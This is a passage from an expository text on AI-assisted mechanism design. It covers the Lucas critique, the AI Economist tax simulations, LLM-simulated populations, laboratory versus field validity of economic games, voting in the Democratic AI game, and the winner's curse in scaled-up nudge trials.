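Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas set out in 1976. Forecasters used to estimate statistical relationships from past data and assume they would hold under a new policy. Lucas argued that they often won't, because the relationships depend on how people responded to the old policy, and people adjust when the policy changes. In the first Democratic AI experiment, for example, contributions fell under equal sharing but rose under the libertarian rule. A forecaster who had seen only the equal-sharing games might have predicted that contributions would fall under the libertarian rule too.

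The critique applies directly to models that imitate people, because these models reproduce what people did under the rules they faced at the time. HCMD-zero reduces the problem by collecting new data whenever the rule changes, but the latest version of the rule is always newer than the latest data.

Economists usually respond by modelling what people want. If preferences about income, effort or fairness stay the same when the policy changes, researchers can work out how people would act under a rule that nobody has tried. AI designers do the same when they give simulated players a goal and let them learn how to reach it. This avoids relying on habits formed under old rules, but it works only if the researchers have chosen the right goal, and past behaviour often isn't enough to identify it. Under the libertarian rule, for example, giving everything is the most profitable choice, so greedy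 and generous players act alike until a new rule makes generosity expensive. *Deep mechanism design* adds that people rarely try unprofitable strategies, so there is little data on how they would behave if those strategies became profitable.

The critique therefore applies to both kinds of model. A model that imitates past behavior can reproduce habits that people would drop under a new policy, and a goal-based model can be built on the researchers' mistaken idea of what people want. The second problem may explain why the rule made for selfish players failed.

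### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) studied income tax using simulated workers driven by goals rather than imitation. The team, mostly at the software company Salesforce, trained the workers together with a tax planner, so that the workers could change their behaviour whenever the taxes changed.

The workers live in a small computer world called Gather-Trade-Build. They move around a map, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. In the first version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2020), there were four workers, and they differed in skill. The least skilled earned 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Each worker learned to maximize:

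utility = (coins^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) − labour

The exponent makes each extra coin worth less than the one before, and η (which must be above 0) sets how quickly the value falls. Moving, gathering, trading and building all add to labour. The workers specialized without being programmed to. Those with low skill gathered and sold materials, and the most skilled mainly built houses.

The game has ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets, and at the end of the period all workers receive an equal share of the revenue. The planner's score is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini coefficient, so equality is 0 when one worker owns everything and 1 when all own the same.

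In this two-level training, the workers learn how to earn under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes work given how the workers respond. Because both learn at once, each has to adapt to the other's changing behavior. Early in training the planner sets rates more or less at random, and workers can learn from very high rates that effort is never worthwhile. The team therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes under a ceiling that rose gradually from 10 to 100 percent.

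*The AI Economist* (2021), a later preprint, presents this approach as a way around the Lucas critique. It does deal with outdated habits, because the workers relearn their behaviour under each new tax schedule. But the researchers decided what the workers want and can do, and neither changes with the policy, so how well the approach answers the critique depends on how good those decisions were.

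#### What the planner and the workers learned

The strongest rival was a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best tax rate at a given income:

rate = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + α × e)

G is the weight society puts on extra income for people above that level, α describes how incomes are distributed around it, and e, the elasticity, measures how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. With G = 0.5 and α = 1.5, the best rate is 62.5 percent if e is 0.2 and 25 percent if e is 1. The best rate therefore depends heavily on e, which economists find hard to measure. No one has to give the AI planner a figure for e, but one is implicit in how the simulated workers value coins and effort.

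In the 2020 simulations, the planner scored 16 percent higher than the Saez formula. Equality was 47 percent higher and productivity 11 percent lower than in an economy without taxes. Zheng and colleagues report that in a much simpler, one-step economy, the planner recovered the tax policy that is optimal in economic theory. This is good evidence that the training works, but it doesn't show that the simulated workers resemble real ones.

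The workers also learned to game the tax. Suppose the rate is 70 percent on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 30 percent on anything above. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 140 in tax. One who earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays 100. The most skilled workers discovered this kind of trick and alternated between high and low incomes, and the planner still beat its rivals. But simulated workers can find only the loopholes that exist in their world. They can't move abroad, pay themselves through a company or hire an accountant. (Paying human players to look for loopholes is a separate test.)

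According to *Deep mechanism design*, the planner in the original study set marginal rates above 50 percent at all income levels, and up to 80 percent on lower incomes. These rates can still help the poor in the simulation because everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. A worker who earns 10 coins, pays 8 in tax and receives a share of 30 ends up with 32. The review expresses doubt that voters would accept such rates. Nothing in training discouraged high rates, since the simulated workers' objectives include their own coins and labour but not whether a tax is fair.

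#### The test with human players

The 2020 version also tested an AI-designed tax on people recruited through Amazon's crowdwork site. For this test, the team dropped trading from the game because no version of the trading screen was usable enough. It also stopped counting walking and gathering as labour, and increased the labour counted for building by half. People produced less than the simulated workers, so the team divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three. Players faced one fixed tax schedule, with high rates on middle incomes, instead of taxes that the planner adjusted during play. The team had picked this schedule from several that did well in simulation.

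The AI tax matched the Saez formula on equality times productivity, the score the planner had trained on, and clearly beat only the economy without taxes. The 16 percent advantage from the simulation didn't appear. The AI tax did beat all three alternatives on another measure, which gives more weight to players who end up with less. The main results show each measure for a different batch of games, and output varied widely from game to game. *Deep mechanism design* calls the results "somewhat equivocal" and notes that they come from an earlier version of the paper.

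Some of that variation came from people blocking one another's access to wood and stone, or trapping other players in corners. The lack of trading may have encouraged this, since workers who can sell to each other gain less from shutting others out. The planner had designed its tax for simulated workers, who never blocked or trapped each other. The researchers said they did not endorse the tax schedule for use in the real economy.

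### Populations of language models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly built simulated people from large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. These models are trained on an enormous amount of writing about how people think and behave, so a researcher can describe a person in words and use the model to predict what that person would do. This seems to remove the need to collect game data or choose a goal for everyone.

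In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used one small language model to play up to 100 American workers. Each worker has a written biography based on census statistics. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and resents high taxes. The workers read about their recent income and taxes, then choose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. The same model also plays the planner, which proposes changes to the tax rates and improves by reading a record of which earlier rates did best.

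The simulated incomes match US data closely, but that match doesn't extend to how workers respond to a tax, which comes from the language model and a utility formula like the one in the AI Economist. In one version, the formula adds a penalty for dissatisfied workers that halves their utility when they are mismatched by one tax bracket. The size of this penalty is a modelling choice, and the value of any tax in the simulation depends on it.

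In that version, the planner's tax raised social welfare by 93 percent over current US rates, while a Saez-style schedule raised it by 114 percent. A Saez schedule also outperformed the planner's tax in the other version. The researchers found both Saez schedules by searching outward from the planner's own solution. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the planner as improving on Saez.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect a new planner every year, and they argue that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules evolve along with the economy. Although elections keep the rules in step with the simulated workers, they don't make those workers respond to a new tax as real people would, which is what the critique is about. The elections also reproduced a familiar danger in a society of three, where two workers kept electing each other as planner and the third ended up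 about 25 percent worse off.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months. Each household decided how much to work and spend, and reviewed its past decisions every quarter. The study compared a language-model planner with the Saez formula, US federal rates and no tax, but only within the simulation. From around month 40, the planner scored higher than all three on equality multiplied by productivity.

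The economy without taxes was the least productive in TaxAgent and the most productive in the AI Economist. A finance ministry asking whether redistribution reduces output would get opposite answers from the two simulations. The results differ because the researchers built the two worlds differently, and comparing tax policies within either one can't show which is closer to reality.

By 2026 the simulated populations were far larger. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers descriptions of 500 million people. One of its exercises uses financial records from 1,060 urban Chinese households to simulate the income tax cut of October 2018, which raised the monthly tax-free allowance from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan. The records can show whether the simulated households spend about the right amount in a year, but they can't directly confirm the estimated effect of the tax cut. That effect is the difference between a simulation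 with the cut and one without it, and no real household lived through both. The researchers also hadn't established that these households were absent from the data used to develop the models, so some of the accuracy could come from prior exposure to the same records.

*Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on jobs, warns that simulated behaviour can reflect the quirks and biases of the language model instead of the population being simulated. Simulating more people with the same model repeats those biases rather than correcting them.

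### Matching the total and missing the people

The clearest check on simulated people is to compare them with real people in the same game. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, reran a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with language models in place of the human players. Each player in a network chooses every round whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Two neighbours who cooperate get 7 points each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. If both defect, neither gets anything.

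The nine language models in the study produced very different levels of cooperation. Meta's Llama 4 matched people best. Its group totals resembled those of human groups, with cooperation falling in the early rounds and then levelling off. The researchers chose Llama 4 for the rest of the study because of this agreement, so the agreement is less impressive than it seems.

The simulation matched individual behaviour less well. When the network was a regular grid, people cooperated in 36.8 percent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The simulated players averaged 29.1 percent, with a standard deviation of only 6.9 points. If both distributions were bell-shaped, a policy that penalized anyone who cooperated less than 15 percent of the time would penalize about 10 percent of real players but only 2 percent of simulated ones. A designer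 relying on the simulation would badly underestimate how many people the policy penalizes.

The gap in spread was smaller on an irregular network, where some players had many more neighbours than others. Even there, the distribution of human behaviour was closer to that of imaginary players who cooperated purely at random, all at the same average rate as people. (Starting from the human average gave those random players an advantage.)

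The simulated players also followed different rules from people. People's choices depended on what their neighbours had just done and on whether they themselves had cooperated or defected. The language model reproduced some of this, but its responses were often steeper, and on the regular grid its response after defecting was the opposite of people's. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with random ones brought the spread closer to the human one in most set-ups, but it did not correct these responses. This failure is more serious for policy design, because a redistribution rule works by changing how people respond to one another. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that matching totals may be enough to forecast a total under similar conditions, but not to understand how individuals would react to an intervention.

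Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated survey answers can match broad averages but vary too little and shift with the prompt's wording, according to *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026).

Many simulations are validated less thoroughly than this. Larooij and Törnberg, cited in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), found that 15 of 35 studies of such agents relied solely on subjective judgement for validation. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) notes that most work checks whether the behaviour looks plausible or matches controlled experiments, not whether it predicts real-world outcomes.

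Newer language models may imitate people better than the ones in these tests, but being more capable doesn't guarantee that they will. Developers train the models to be helpful assistants, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest that this training narrows the models' range of behaviour. A simulated population needs to include stubborn, careless and spiteful people to show how a policy will work.

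### Cheap screening and its conditions

The best evidence in favour of simulated people comes from *General Social Agents* by Manning and Horton (2026), who tried to use language models to predict behaviour in games that nobody had played. Both have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which makes software for such simulations, but they registered their experiments in advance. They point out that it is easy to write instructions that fit one dataset. If people sharing $20 usually give away $6 to $9, a model told to offer a random amount in that range will match them, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. A model told to be self-interested but fair might predict behaviour in both games.

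They therefore used only instructions based on a theory of behaviour, in this case how many steps ahead people reason about an opponent. They found the mix of reasoning levels that best fitted the play of fewer than 200 people in one game, and checked that the same mix predicted play in variants of that game. Months later they defined a family of 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, the simulated players gave 1.54 times as much probability to the moves people actually made as the same language model did without special instructions, and 1.38 and 1.48 times as much as two standard theories did.

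This is a strong result, and the random draw means it holds on average for the whole family of games. It doesn't extend to games outside the family, and it covers only people's first moves. The problems in a public goods game develop over many rounds as players learn what others do, so predicting first-round contributions would reveal little about whether the fund lasts to the tenth round.

Even imperfect predictions can be useful for screening. A designer with thousands of possible rules can discard most of them in simulation and spend the budget for human players on the few that remain. The simple rule for the common pool of flowers came about this way. Mistakes at this stage do little harm as long as the test with people follows. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) similarly argues that simulations should support decision-makers in early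 planning and never replace them.

Critics want stricter conditions once a simulation influences a real decision. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, start from the fact that nobody can check a prediction about a policy that no government adopted. They argue that the people who would live under a policy should help choose which scenarios to run and which outcomes to measure, and should be able to contest the results. They also want a named person to be responsible for each choice in the simulation, and they argue that whoever commissions it should not control its validation. They ask for additional conditions for marginalized groups because historical records partly reflect past discrimination, and a model that matches those records can make that discrimination look like a neutral technical finding.

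These demands would make simulation slower and more expensive, and its low cost is much of its appeal. They are reasonable for a ministry that wants to cite a simulation as grounds for changing people's taxes, but would be excessive for a researcher who is discarding bad sharing rules before a laboratory test. Independent validation is probably the most important demand, because in the tax simulations described here, the teams that built the simulated populations also judged how well their planners did.

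For small games, researchers could already measure how far simulated votes differ from real ones by adapting Manning and Horton's method. They could define a family of sharing rules in advance, draw some at random, have people play and vote under each, and compare the results with the simulated votes. A government can't try out randomly chosen national tax systems, so it would have no comparable estimate of how wrong its simulated taxpayers are.

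## What choices in a game show about behaviour and votes outside it

Testing a rule on human players removes the doubts about simulated ones, but the players are still a stand-in for citizens. Treating HCRM's results as advice for a government means assuming both that people would behave under a real policy roughly as they did in the game and that they would support the policy if asked to vote on it. Either assumption could be true without the other. For example, people might pay a new tax as predicted but vote out the government that introduced it.

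### Stakes, scrutiny and context

The best-known doubts about the first claim come from Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (List is the economist who later wrote about voltage drops.) They start from a simple model of a person choosing an action:

utility = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action, W is its effect on the person's wealth, and M is the moral satisfaction or discomfort it brings, which depends on the stakes v, the strength of social norms n, and the amount of scrutiny s. When someone chooses between a stock fund and a bond fund, only W matters. When the profitable choice seems wrong, people give up some money to avoid it, and they give up more if others are watching. Laboratory experiments usually involve low stakes and close scrutiny, so the same person can be generous there and selfish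 elsewhere even if their preferences stay the same.

List's own experiment with sports-card dealers illustrates the effect of scrutiny. In the laboratory, dealers who were offered a higher price supplied a better card, although the rules didn't oblige them to. List then sent undercover buyers to dealers at a card show. When the dealers thought a buyer couldn't have the card professionally graded, or was unlikely to return, price and quality were barely related.

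In another experiment, players divided $10 between themselves and a passive stranger. Under normal conditions, 46 percent gave at least $3. When the experimenter couldn't tell who gave what, only 16 percent did, though Levitt and List note that two other studies cast doubt on this result.

The evidence on stakes is mixed. When one team raised the sum from $10 to $100, the median offer fell from 40 to 20 percent, although it rose in dollars from $4 to $20. Another team found no visible difference between $10 and $40.

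Context is harder to control, because players bring some of it with them. When researchers ran a public goods game with the Orma of Kenya, the players recognized it as a *harambee*, a local collection for building a road or a school, and gave generously. Players in the Democratic AI game divided their coins between a "project" and a "private account", and nobody knows how they would have responded to the word "tax".

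These arguments weaken some results from the game more than others. Under equal sharing, people lose money on each coin they contribute, so in Levitt and List's model contributions depend on moral motives and would probably be lower where stakes are high and nobody is watching. HCRM makes contributing profitable, so the model gives little reason to expect HCRM's advantage over equal sharing to disappear. The model gives more reason to doubt that total contributions would be as high as they were in the game.

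### The same people in the game and in the field

A more direct check is to observe the same people inside and outside the game. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, recruited 363 people in London, mostly current and former students. The participants played seven games, including a public goods game in which four players each had £10 and contributions to a common fund were doubled. On another day, as each participant left the laboratory with £30 in cash, a stranger asked them to help carry boxes, lend a phone, or give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's research fund.

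The researchers compared eight game decisions with the five situations and with a sixth measure that pooled the three requests for money. One of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. People behaved fairly consistently across the games, so the games measured something stable, but that didn't predict who would help the stranger.

The study could easily have missed weak relationships. Each situation involved only 44 to 73 people, and with 50 people a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. Contributions in the public goods game didn't correlate significantly with the pooled measure either, though it covered about 180 people and a correlation of about 0.15 would have been enough. But carrying a box for a stranger has little in common with sharing a fund among four people.

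The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), adds a meta-analysis of earlier research. Across those studies, 39.7 percent of the correlations between game and field behaviour were statistically significant, and the average correlation was 0.14. At that average, behaviour in a game accounts for about 2 percent (0.14 squared) of the variation in behaviour outside it. Even this may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results.

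The games predict behaviour better among people who make their living from a shared resource. *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience* (Fehr and Leibbrandt, 2011) found that fishermen who contributed more in a public goods game exploited their common fishing ground less. Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt (2017) found that fishermen who gave more in such a game were also, by their own account, more likely to denounce free riders.

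*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, 2010) compared 49 groups that managed forests together in Ethiopia. Groups with more "conditional cooperators", people who contribute when others do, had healthier forests and spent more effort on patrolling. A later paper by Rustagi on Ethiopian forests concluded that success takes both formal rules and civic-minded users who enforce them. A rule copied from one community to another could therefore produce different results.

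In these studies, people faced the same kind of problem in the game and in the field, which may explain why the two agree better here than in the London results. Rustagi also compared whole groups, which averages out some of the noise in individual choices.

However, people do not always behave the same way in a game and outside it, even when the problem is similar and the players are the same kind of people. In *From the lab to the field*, Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2010) set up a social dilemma at a Dutch trout pond. Recreational fishermen, in anonymous groups of four, fished for six periods of 40 minutes and could each catch up to two trout per period. For each fish a man caught below that limit, the other three in his group each received €2. If nobody had fished, each man would have earned €72, well above the researchers' generous estimate of what the fishing and the fish were worth.

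Nobody held back. The men fished as hard and caught as many trout as a comparison group without the payments. (They still earned an average of €49.60, because trout often don't bite. Without the comparison group, this could have looked like cooperation.)

The same pool of fishermen cooperated in a laboratory version, and they cooperated more than students did. Further treatments ruled out the setting and the mixture of money and fish as explanations. That left the activity itself, since the men would give up money or imaginary fish for the group but wouldn't stop fishing. Contributing in a redistribution game means pressing a button, whereas under a real policy it might mean working an extra shift or declaring income that the tax office can't see. The trout pond results suggest that people may treat those choices differently.

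The pond was a harsher test than the Democratic AI game in one respect, because a man who let a fish go received nothing for it, whereas HCRM rewards those who contribute. The result is therefore better evidence about appeals to the common good than about a rule that pays people to cooperate.

### In defence of the laboratory

Levitt and List's article started a long argument. Armin Falk and James Heckman replied in Science in 2009 that tight control is the purpose of a laboratory, and that field results are just as specific to their setting as laboratory results. Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist, argued in 2011 that when researchers deliberately match a laboratory task to a field setting, the results usually agree. He also argued that an experiment can add to general knowledge without predicting behaviour in any particular place. Levitt and List accept part of this, agreeing that an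 artificial setting can be the right one for testing a theory.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) provide evidence for the matching argument in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*. They ran four versions of a game in which students decided how much of about €5 to give away. Days later, after another session, the same students walked past a charity collector on a university square without knowing that the encounter was part of the study.

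When the recipient in the game was another student, the correlation between giving in the game and the real donation was 0.21. Replacing the student with a charity made little difference. The correlation rose by 0.40 when the students also had to earn the money first, and it reached 0.65 when a collector asked for the money in person. Giving in the last version accounted for 43 percent of the variation in real donations, compared with 4 percent in the first.

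The improvement applied only to the situation the game copied. Neither of the last two versions predicted who would follow up an emailed invitation to volunteer. Real donations didn't predict that either, with a correlation of 0.02 across 366 people. This supports Falk and Heckman, because someone who had studied only donations in the field would have been just as wrong about volunteering.

Whether people earned the money is the detail that matters most for redistribution. Average gifts to charity fell from €2.24 to €1.34 when students had worked for the money, and the share who gave nothing rose from 15 to 47 percent. Players in the Democratic AI game received free coins every round, while most taxes fall on money that people feel they have earned. A new test of HCRM could cheaply make the game more like a tax by having players earn their unequal incomes.

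Much of this debate is about whether people who give more in a game also give more outside it. A government choosing between sharing rules, however, needs to know whether the rule that drew more contributions in the game would also draw more outside it. Correlations between what individuals give in the two settings can't settle that. If everyone gave half as much outside the game, the correlation would be perfect and the ranking of the rules would stay the same, but a budget based on the game would be short by half. The ranking could also stay the same with no correlation, if the incentives affected different people in each setting. The studies described here allow some trust in the direction in which HCRM's incentives push people, but much less in the amounts.

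### What the players had when they voted

The claim about support rests on different evidence, and the players who provided it had advantages over citizens. They had played ten rounds under each rule. They also knew before trying either one that they would have to choose between them, so they had a reason to pay attention.

After each round of the game, a screen showed what all four players had kept and paid in, which also revealed their incomes. Koster and colleagues had assigned those incomes by chance, so a player who received ten coins could not claim to deserve more than a player who received two. Outside the game, citizens can only guess what most other people earn, and they disagree about who deserves their income.

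Players had little at stake, since the whole session paid at most £8 and the vote affected only four more rounds. The game also had no parties, campaigns or newspapers to tell players what a rule meant, and no organized groups with something to lose.

After voting, players answered seven questions about the two rules. The best predictor of their vote by far was which rule they thought would make them better off. Their views on fairness, cooperation and transparency also predicted it, so the votes were mostly but not entirely self-interested. Players rated HCRM as more transparent and predictable than an equal split, which is a much simpler rule. They may have rated the rule they liked highly on every question, so a high transparency rating may not mean they understood how it worked.

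The display may have influenced them too. Each results screen first showed the fund divided equally, labelled as the "original" earnings, and next to it the amounts after the referee's changes. In the earlier example, a head with 10 coins gives 2 and three tails each give all 4 of theirs. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the screen would show each tail going up from 5.6 to 7.0 coins and the head going down from 5.6 to 1.4. If the screen had started from what each player's own contribution had grown into, it would show each tail going from 6.4 to 7.0 and the head from 3.2 to 1.4. The payouts are the same, but the tails' gain and the head's loss both look less than half as large.

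A payslip resembles the second display because it first shows what the person earned and then what the state takes. Both rules in each vote used the same display, so the display didn't obviously favour HCRM over the liberal egalitarian formula. But it put the equal split at a disadvantage, because a referee who shared equally appeared to do nothing. Koster and colleagues didn't test another display.

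### Votes, probabilities and minorities

The voting system in the game also differed from an election. Each of the four votes moved a rule's chance of being replayed by 25 percentage points. If one rule paid a player one coin more per round, voting for it was worth 0.25 × 4 rounds × 1 coin, or one coin on average, however the others voted. In a national election, a single vote almost never changes the result, so people can vote out of loyalty or principle and lose practically nothing by it. The game measured which rule players wanted to earn money under, which is only one of the things people express when they vote in an election.

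The lottery also protected minorities. A player who lost three to one still had a 25 percent chance of getting the rule they wanted. A majority vote would have given that player no chance, but this would not have affected the AI designer's score, which was based on the expected number of votes.

Under the formula that Koster and colleagues used for virtual votes, a rule can gain votes while reducing the players' total income. Two identical rules would split the four votes evenly. Now suppose that over ten rounds a new rule gives each of the three tails one extra round's income and takes five rounds' income from the head. Each tail votes for it with a probability of about 80 percent and the head with a probability close to zero, so its expected total rises from 2 votes to about 2.4. If the tails receive 2 coins a round and the head receives 10, the tails gain 6 coins between them and the head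 loses 50. Taking even more from the head would barely reduce the expected total, because the chance of winning the head's vote is already near zero.

In the actual game, the power to stop contributing protected the head, because stopping hurt the tails too. A minority has some protection from a vote-maximizing designer if the majority depends on its contributions, but people with little to contribute, such as those too ill to work, have none.

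*Deep mechanism design* describes training on votes as a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and political leadership. The review suggests choosing participants more carefully, using more sophisticated voting rules, and perhaps using language models to help people reach agreement through discussion. The first two would change whose preferences count and how, but they alone wouldn't guarantee anyone a minimum.

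### Voting after a real trial

Citizens occasionally vote on a policy after living under it. In a trial from January to July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers 10 to 20 kronor each time they crossed a ring around the inner city on a weekday, up to 60 kronor a day. Traffic across the ring fell by about a fifth. In polls before the trial, around a third of residents supported the charge. In a referendum that September, about 53 percent of the valid votes in the city were for keeping it. The charge became permanent in 2007, and support continued to rise. Edinburgh held a vote on a similar charge in 2005 without a trial first, and roughly three-quarters of voters opposed it.

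This supports the Democratic AI design's choice to let players experience both rules before voting. People's opinion of a policy before they have tried it can be a poor guide to their opinion afterwards, so these votes measure something an ordinary opinion poll would miss.

Stockholm's politicians had to impose the congestion charge on a sceptical public before anyone could come to like it. A vote by players who have already tried a rule in a game can't show whether a government would introduce it. The result of Stockholm's vote also depended on who was asked. Several neighbouring municipalities, home to many of the commuters who paid the charge, held their own votes, and a majority there opposed it. Experience doesn't always win people over, either. Gothenburg introduced a congestion charge in 2013, and about 57 percent voted against it in a referendum the next year, though the city kept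 it.

A redistribution rule would be harder to try out this way. Drivers in Stockholm could see emptier streets within days, but people may take years to change how much they work, save or declare in response to a tax. If they know the rule will last only seven months, they may wait for it to end.

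## Why the first estimate of a successful policy tends to be too high

Suppose a government pilots a policy with typical citizens under ordinary conditions, likes the result, and repeats the trial with equally typical citizens. The second trial will probably show a smaller effect, even though the policy is the same, because the government chose to repeat the trial after seeing a good result, and good results are usually partly due to luck.

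Economists call this the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions. When companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the highest bidder tends to be one that overestimated the size. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a 1969 sale of drilling rights in Alaska, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Choosing policies by their trial results has a similar effect, because chance has often inflated the best results.

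### A worked example

Take a policy with a true effect of 0.10 SD and a trial with 200 people in each of two groups. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate from the truth, is then 0.10 SD. Suppose that journals publish the trial only if its estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimate has to exceed 0.196, almost twice the true effect, so every published trial was lucky. If many teams run this trial, the average published result is:

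average published effect = true effect + standard error × φ(z) ÷ (1 − Φ(z))

Here z is the distance from the true effect to the threshold in standard errors, (0.196 − 0.10) ÷ 0.10 = 0.96. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, about 0.252, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve beyond z, about 0.169. The average comes to 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.252 ÷ 0.169, or about 0.25 SD. A government that then delivered the policy perfectly would measure 0.10 and appear to have lost 60 percent of the effect.

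Larger trials reduce the problem:

| People in the trial | Standard error | Share of trials published | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 52% | 0.14 |
| 6,400 | 0.025 | 98% | 0.10 |

The third column also shows each trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting the real effect. Low power alone does not bias the average estimate, because the small trials would also average 0.10 if journals published every trial.

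The same formula covers List's false positives, where the true effect is zero. With 400 people, published trials of a useless policy would average 0.23 SD, almost the same as for the policy that works. Trials of the useless policy would be published much less often (2.5 percent of the time instead of 17), but readers can't see how many trials went unpublished.

### Nudges in journals and in government

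The best measurement of this problem in public policy comes from nudges, which change how a choice is presented, for example through a reminder or a simpler letter, without changing people's options or financial incentives. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the results of every trial that two American "nudge units" had run since 2015. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mainly with cities. In one trial, members of the armed forces received a simpler, more personal email about re-enrolling in a savings plan.

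The researchers kept randomized trials that had a clear comparison group, no cash incentives and a yes-or-no outcome. That left 126 trials of 241 nudges, covering more than 23 million people. For comparison, they applied the same criteria to trials from two reviews of the academic literature, which left 26 trials of 74 nudges and about 505,000 people.

In the academic trials, nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, from a base of 26.0 percent. In the nudge units' trials, the average gain was 1.4 points from a base of 17.3 percent, about a sixth as large.

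The academic trials were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudge compared with 10,006 in the nudge units' trials. They also showed clear signs of selection. DellaVigna and Linos took the most significant nudge in each academic trial and looked at its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Nine of these t-statistics were within one unit above the 1.96 threshold for significance, and only two were within one unit below it. The less precise academic trials also reported larger effects, as in the worked example. The nudge units' trials showed neither pattern.

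### Separating selection from different nudges

The two groups of researchers also tested different kinds of nudges. In the academic trials, 28 percent of the nudges involved in-person contact, and these had an average effect of 14.8 points. Fewer than 1 percent of the nudge units' nudges involved in-person contact, because the units relied on emails, letters and postcards.

Simple statistical adjustment can't separate the two explanations. Adjusting for the type of nudge, the base rate and the delay before the outcome was measured cuts the gap from 7.3 points to 2.4. Adjusting only for statistical power eliminates the gap. In-person trials also tended to be small, so adjusting for one explanation probably also adjusts partly for the other.

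DellaVigna and Linos therefore modelled how results get published. In their model, true effects vary from trial to trial, chance adds an error that depends on the trial's size, and trials without a significant result are less likely to appear. This selective publication includes studies that researchers never wrote up and studies that journals rejected. The model fitted the data best when trials without a significant result were a tenth as likely to appear as the others. It estimated the average true effect of the academic nudges at 3.9 points instead of 8.7, which closes 66 percent of the gap.

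A second version of the model adds the features of the nudges. It assumes that the effects in all the trials come from the same overall distribution, but that some kinds of nudge are more likely to have a large effect. Selective publication then explains 77 percent of the gap, and the features of the nudges explain about 20 percent. DellaVigna and Linos summarize the share explained by selective publication as about 70 percent.

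The researchers also simulated publishing the nudge units' results as selectively as academic results. With the units' own large samples, the average published effect would have been 2.4 points instead of 1.4. With samples as small as the academic ones, it would have been about 3.4. With small samples but no selective publication, the average would have stayed at 1.4.

The 70 percent figure is much less certain than it sounds. The 66 percent estimate has a standard error of 26 points, and the correction relies on only 26 trials. The data are consistent with anything from about 15 percent to the whole gap. The 2020 working paper, *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos), concluded that publication bias could account for the full difference. The evidence that selection inflated the academic results is strong, but the estimate of its share could easily change again.

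Academics' larger effects probably don't come from designing better nudges, because the federal unit's trials that involved a faculty member averaged only 1.0 point.

Reading the published literature also seems to have misled the experts. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' average effect, the median academic said 4.0 points, while the median practitioner said 1.95, which was much closer to the actual effect.

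### How much of the effect was ever there

The researchers estimate that nudges in the academic trials had a true effect of 3.9 points, less than half the original 8.7. The effect in the nudge units was 1.4 points, and the gap between 3.9 and 1.4 could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Treating the academic trials as pilots and the nudge units as the scale-up, without correcting the 8.7, would suggest that nudges lose 84 percent of their effect in government.

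Some of the remaining difference may be a real loss from scaling up. A university team can talk to a few hundred people face to face, while an agency contacting a million will usually send a letter. But the comparison didn't track individual nudges from journals into government, so it can't show how much any one nudge's effect shrank. The 1.4-point gain may also be well worth having, because adding a sentence to a letter that a city already sends costs almost nothing.

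*Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2022, revised 2025) adds a different reason for the gap, based on 123 nudge trials and two large trials of messages about COVID-19 vaccination. Nudges had less effect on people who were unlikely to act in the first place than on people who were moderately likely to. They also had less effect when researchers measured the outcome broadly. For example, a clinic's reminder might lead some patients to get vaccinated there instead of at a pharmacy, so counting only the clinic's vaccinations would credit the reminder with people who would have been vaccinated anyway. An estimate can therefore be too high even if the trial is large and every result is published.

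Mertens and colleagues (2022) found an average effect of 0.43 SD in a meta-analysis of more than 200 nudge studies. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data that year, correcting for publication bias, and the average fell to 0.04 SD, with a plausible range that reached down to zero. Such corrections depend on assumptions about unpublished studies. The nudge units' records are complete, so they are better evidence on whether nudges work at all, and they show a small average effect that is clearly above zero.

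### Searching thousands of rules

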